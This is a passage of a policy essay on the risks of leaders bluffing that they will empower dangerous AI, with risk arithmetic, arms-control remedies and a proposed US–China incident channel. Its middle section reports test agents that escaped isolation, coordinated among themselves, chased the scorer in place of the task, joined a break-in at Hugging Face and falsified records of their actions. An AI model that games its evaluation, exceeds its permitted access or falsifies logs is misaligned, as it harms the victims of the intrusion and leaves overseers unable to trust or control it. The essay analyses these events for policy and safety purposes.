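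Most leaders in his position have backed down. Nixon let his deadline pass in 1969, Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum over Berlin, and Trump has withdrawn a long series of threats. But each retreat weakens a leader's reputation for accepting disaster, and he may eventually feel he has to act.

A threat to empower AI is riskier than a nuclear threat because it offers more small steps. A president whose bluff has failed can't partly fire a missile, but he can give an AI system access to a few networks for a week and tell himself that he has shown resolve without doing anything drastic. If the system copies itself elsewhere during that week, he can't undo the step.

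Opponents can help prevent this by giving the leader a way to retreat. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for Khrushchev to take his own out of Cuba. The leader can also make threats in private and avoid deadlines, though this makes him look less committed.

### A rival that attacks first or copies the posture

A leader's pretense can also frighten someone else into causing the disaster. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side fears what the other fears. He asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

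Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 1% for reasons of its own, plus half of whatever chance it thinks the other side has of attacking. Both chances then settle at 2%, since 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. If each side is more nervous and adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both settle at 10%, even though their original reasons for attacking haven't changed.

A rival that fears an AI system may try to sabotage it. An attack could provoke retaliation, damage the controls that contain the system, or persuade the leader to activate it before he loses it. A rival may also copy the leader and give its own system more authority so that it can respond as quickly in a crisis. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation is the closest recent example, because it was a reaction to South Korean and American plans to kill Kim Jong Un. No launch has followed, but the law shows how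 a threat to a government can lead it to loosen human control.

The leader can make an actual release less likely by keeping the episode short and privately telling his rival what he will not do. He can't prevent one alone, because the system that gets loose may belong to the rival.

### An AI system that exceeds its instructions

Missiles stay in their silos until a person, or a machine built for the purpose, launches them, but an AI system can do something nobody told it to do, as hundreds did in July 2026.

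OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

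The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked than in finding the answers, which the press had first reported as their goal. One agent organized hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused because it thought the plan was malicious, according to a passage a reader highlighted in a comment on the LessWrong version of the report. Agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small successful falsifications.

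OpenAI acknowledged that the models had gained internet access and entered other companies' systems while operating with reduced safeguards. The reduced safeguards matter for the madman strategy because a leader who wants his AI to look dangerous would reduce them on purpose. He might also instruct it to appear threatening. The agents in the test put a good score ahead of the task it was meant to measure, and a system told to look dangerous might similarly decide that the best way to do so was to cause some damage.

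The incident was far less serious than the catastrophe such a leader would threaten. No government was involved, and nobody had given the agents control of weapons or power grids. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so unlike a fully released system, they could still be stopped. The employee who helped write Hugging Face's own account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Because some tasks were impossible and the safeguards were weaker than usual, nobody can tell from this one test how often agents would do such things in ordinary use.

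The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from the report. They had more material than they could read and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They stated, however, that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

OpenAI could have interrupted the chain of events earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A developer who stops testing at the first such sign and doesn't rely on records that the agents can alter has a much better chance of keeping control. But a leader in a crisis would be reluctant to shut down the system that gave him leverage.

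Governments might also misread an incident like this one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days is long enough for a government to wrongly blame a hostile rival. If the rival's leader had been threatening to release his AI, the victim would probably assume he had done it.

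### How small risks add up

The leader may judge each of these dangers too small to worry about. Suppose each episode of pretending carries a 1% chance that his preparations go wrong, a 0.5% chance that a subordinate grants the system access by mistake, and a 0.5% chance that the system exceeds its instructions. The chance that at least one of these happens is about 2% in a single episode and about 18% over ten, even though the leader never intends a release.

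These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much lower or higher. If each were a tenth as large, the total over ten episodes would be about 2%. The calculation also treats the risks as independent, but a careless government would probably run all of them at once, and a frightened one might become more careful after a near miss. Including the risks from rivals calling the bluff or becoming nervous would increase the total. A release also might not be a catastrophe, because somebody might contain the system after it had done only limited damage.

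Even so, a 2% risk is not worth taking if the release would be catastrophic. If the leader gained 10 from every episode and would lose 1,000 in the disaster, each episode would carry an expected loss of 20 for a gain of 10. He would probably not notice, because he would have an 82% chance of getting through all ten episodes without a release, and by then he might credit his own skill. The ten episodes could also be spread among several leaders, each of whom tried the tactic once or twice and thought the risk negligible.

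### Could the leader just talk?

A leader could announce that he was ready to empower a dangerous system and then leave it disconnected. This would avoid most of the danger from preparations and from the system itself, and is by far the safest version of the strategy for a leader determined to try it. But the threat is weak, because a sane leader can easily say the same thing. If rivals ignore him, he will be tempted to add a demonstration or a test. Talk can also frighten a rival into speeding up its own project, or mislead an official who doesn't know that it is only talk.

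Companies and officials could refuse to help a leader carry out the threat. In 1974, during the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Engineers who believed an AI system was uncontrollable would have a strong reason to refuse to connect it. But a government can replace them, and it may need only a handful of willing people to give the system access, far fewer than a bomber force requires. If rivals expect people to keep refusing, they won't take the threat seriously.

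A more serious objection is that leaders have made nuclear threats for decades, and none has ended in nuclear war. Suppose there had been 50 serious threats. If each had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 0.5%, so the record is strong evidence that the risk was below 10%. If each had carried a 2% risk, that chance would have been about 36%. We therefore can't tell from the record whether a nuclear threat carries a 2% risk or almost none, and we can learn even less from it about systems that can act on their own.

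Sechser and Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that the same record contains few gains to justify the danger. Leaders who took these risks for little in return were lucky to avoid catastrophe.

### Shared authority and verification

The most direct remedy is to prevent any one person from giving a dangerous system new authority. A law could require the agreement of a second official, a panel of engineers or a legislature. This would catch misunderstood orders and slow a leader who was angry that someone had called his bluff. It would also make his threats less believable, so a leader who likes the madman strategy will oppose it. Other officials may have a better objection, which is that a government that needs several signatures could respond too slowly to a real attack. Applying the rule only to new grants of authority, and not to the operation of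 existing defenses, would meet much of that concern.

The United States and China have agreed on something weaker. In Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi went further at Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

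If both governments kept to this, neither could credibly threaten to hand its missiles to a machine. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

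Human involvement also doesn't guarantee shared authority, because the human could be the leader who is making the threat. And an officer with two minutes to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends, a danger that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council raised with VOA.

Verification would help reassure a rival, which would have less reason to attack or copy a system if it could check that the system was disconnected. Verification would also expose a bluff, which may be why a leader would refuse it. Since data centers are hard to inspect from outside, governments would have to begin with something easier to check. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that Washington and Beijing next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Inspectors could examine test results and release procedures without having the software itself, although a government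 could still hide a project from them.

Investigating accidents would be easier to arrange. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. One of the LessWrong commenters wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if necessary. Better incident records would let officials replace the invented percentages with estimates.

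### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been trying to set up an emergency line for AI since 2023. Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In May 2026, alarm over Anthropic's powerful Mythos model led the two governments to explore reviving the idea of an emergency line.

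At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that September, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a meeting by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents".

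A channel could help most after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could tell Beijing within hours that it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorized access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the channel. He told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

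A leader who is pretending to be reckless could misuse the line to alarm the other government with the message "We may have lost control of our system," which would sound more official there than at a rally. After one such bluff, the other government might not believe a real warning. Warnings would therefore need to include technical evidence that the other side could check, which intelligence agencies may not want to share.

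The channel may also close when it is needed most. China suspended talks with the United States on safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The talks did not resume until April 2024 (UA.News, *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. It would help if engineers on each side already knew whom to call and the line didn't depend on how well the presidents were getting along.

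By December most of the plan had yet to be carried out. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published on 11 November, that the dialogue would cover testing methods and a direct channel for warning of serious incidents. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and neither government appears to have announced a result by the start of December.

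Relations had since become more difficult. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November, and China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. But Beijing extended its pause on export controls for several critical minerals, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.
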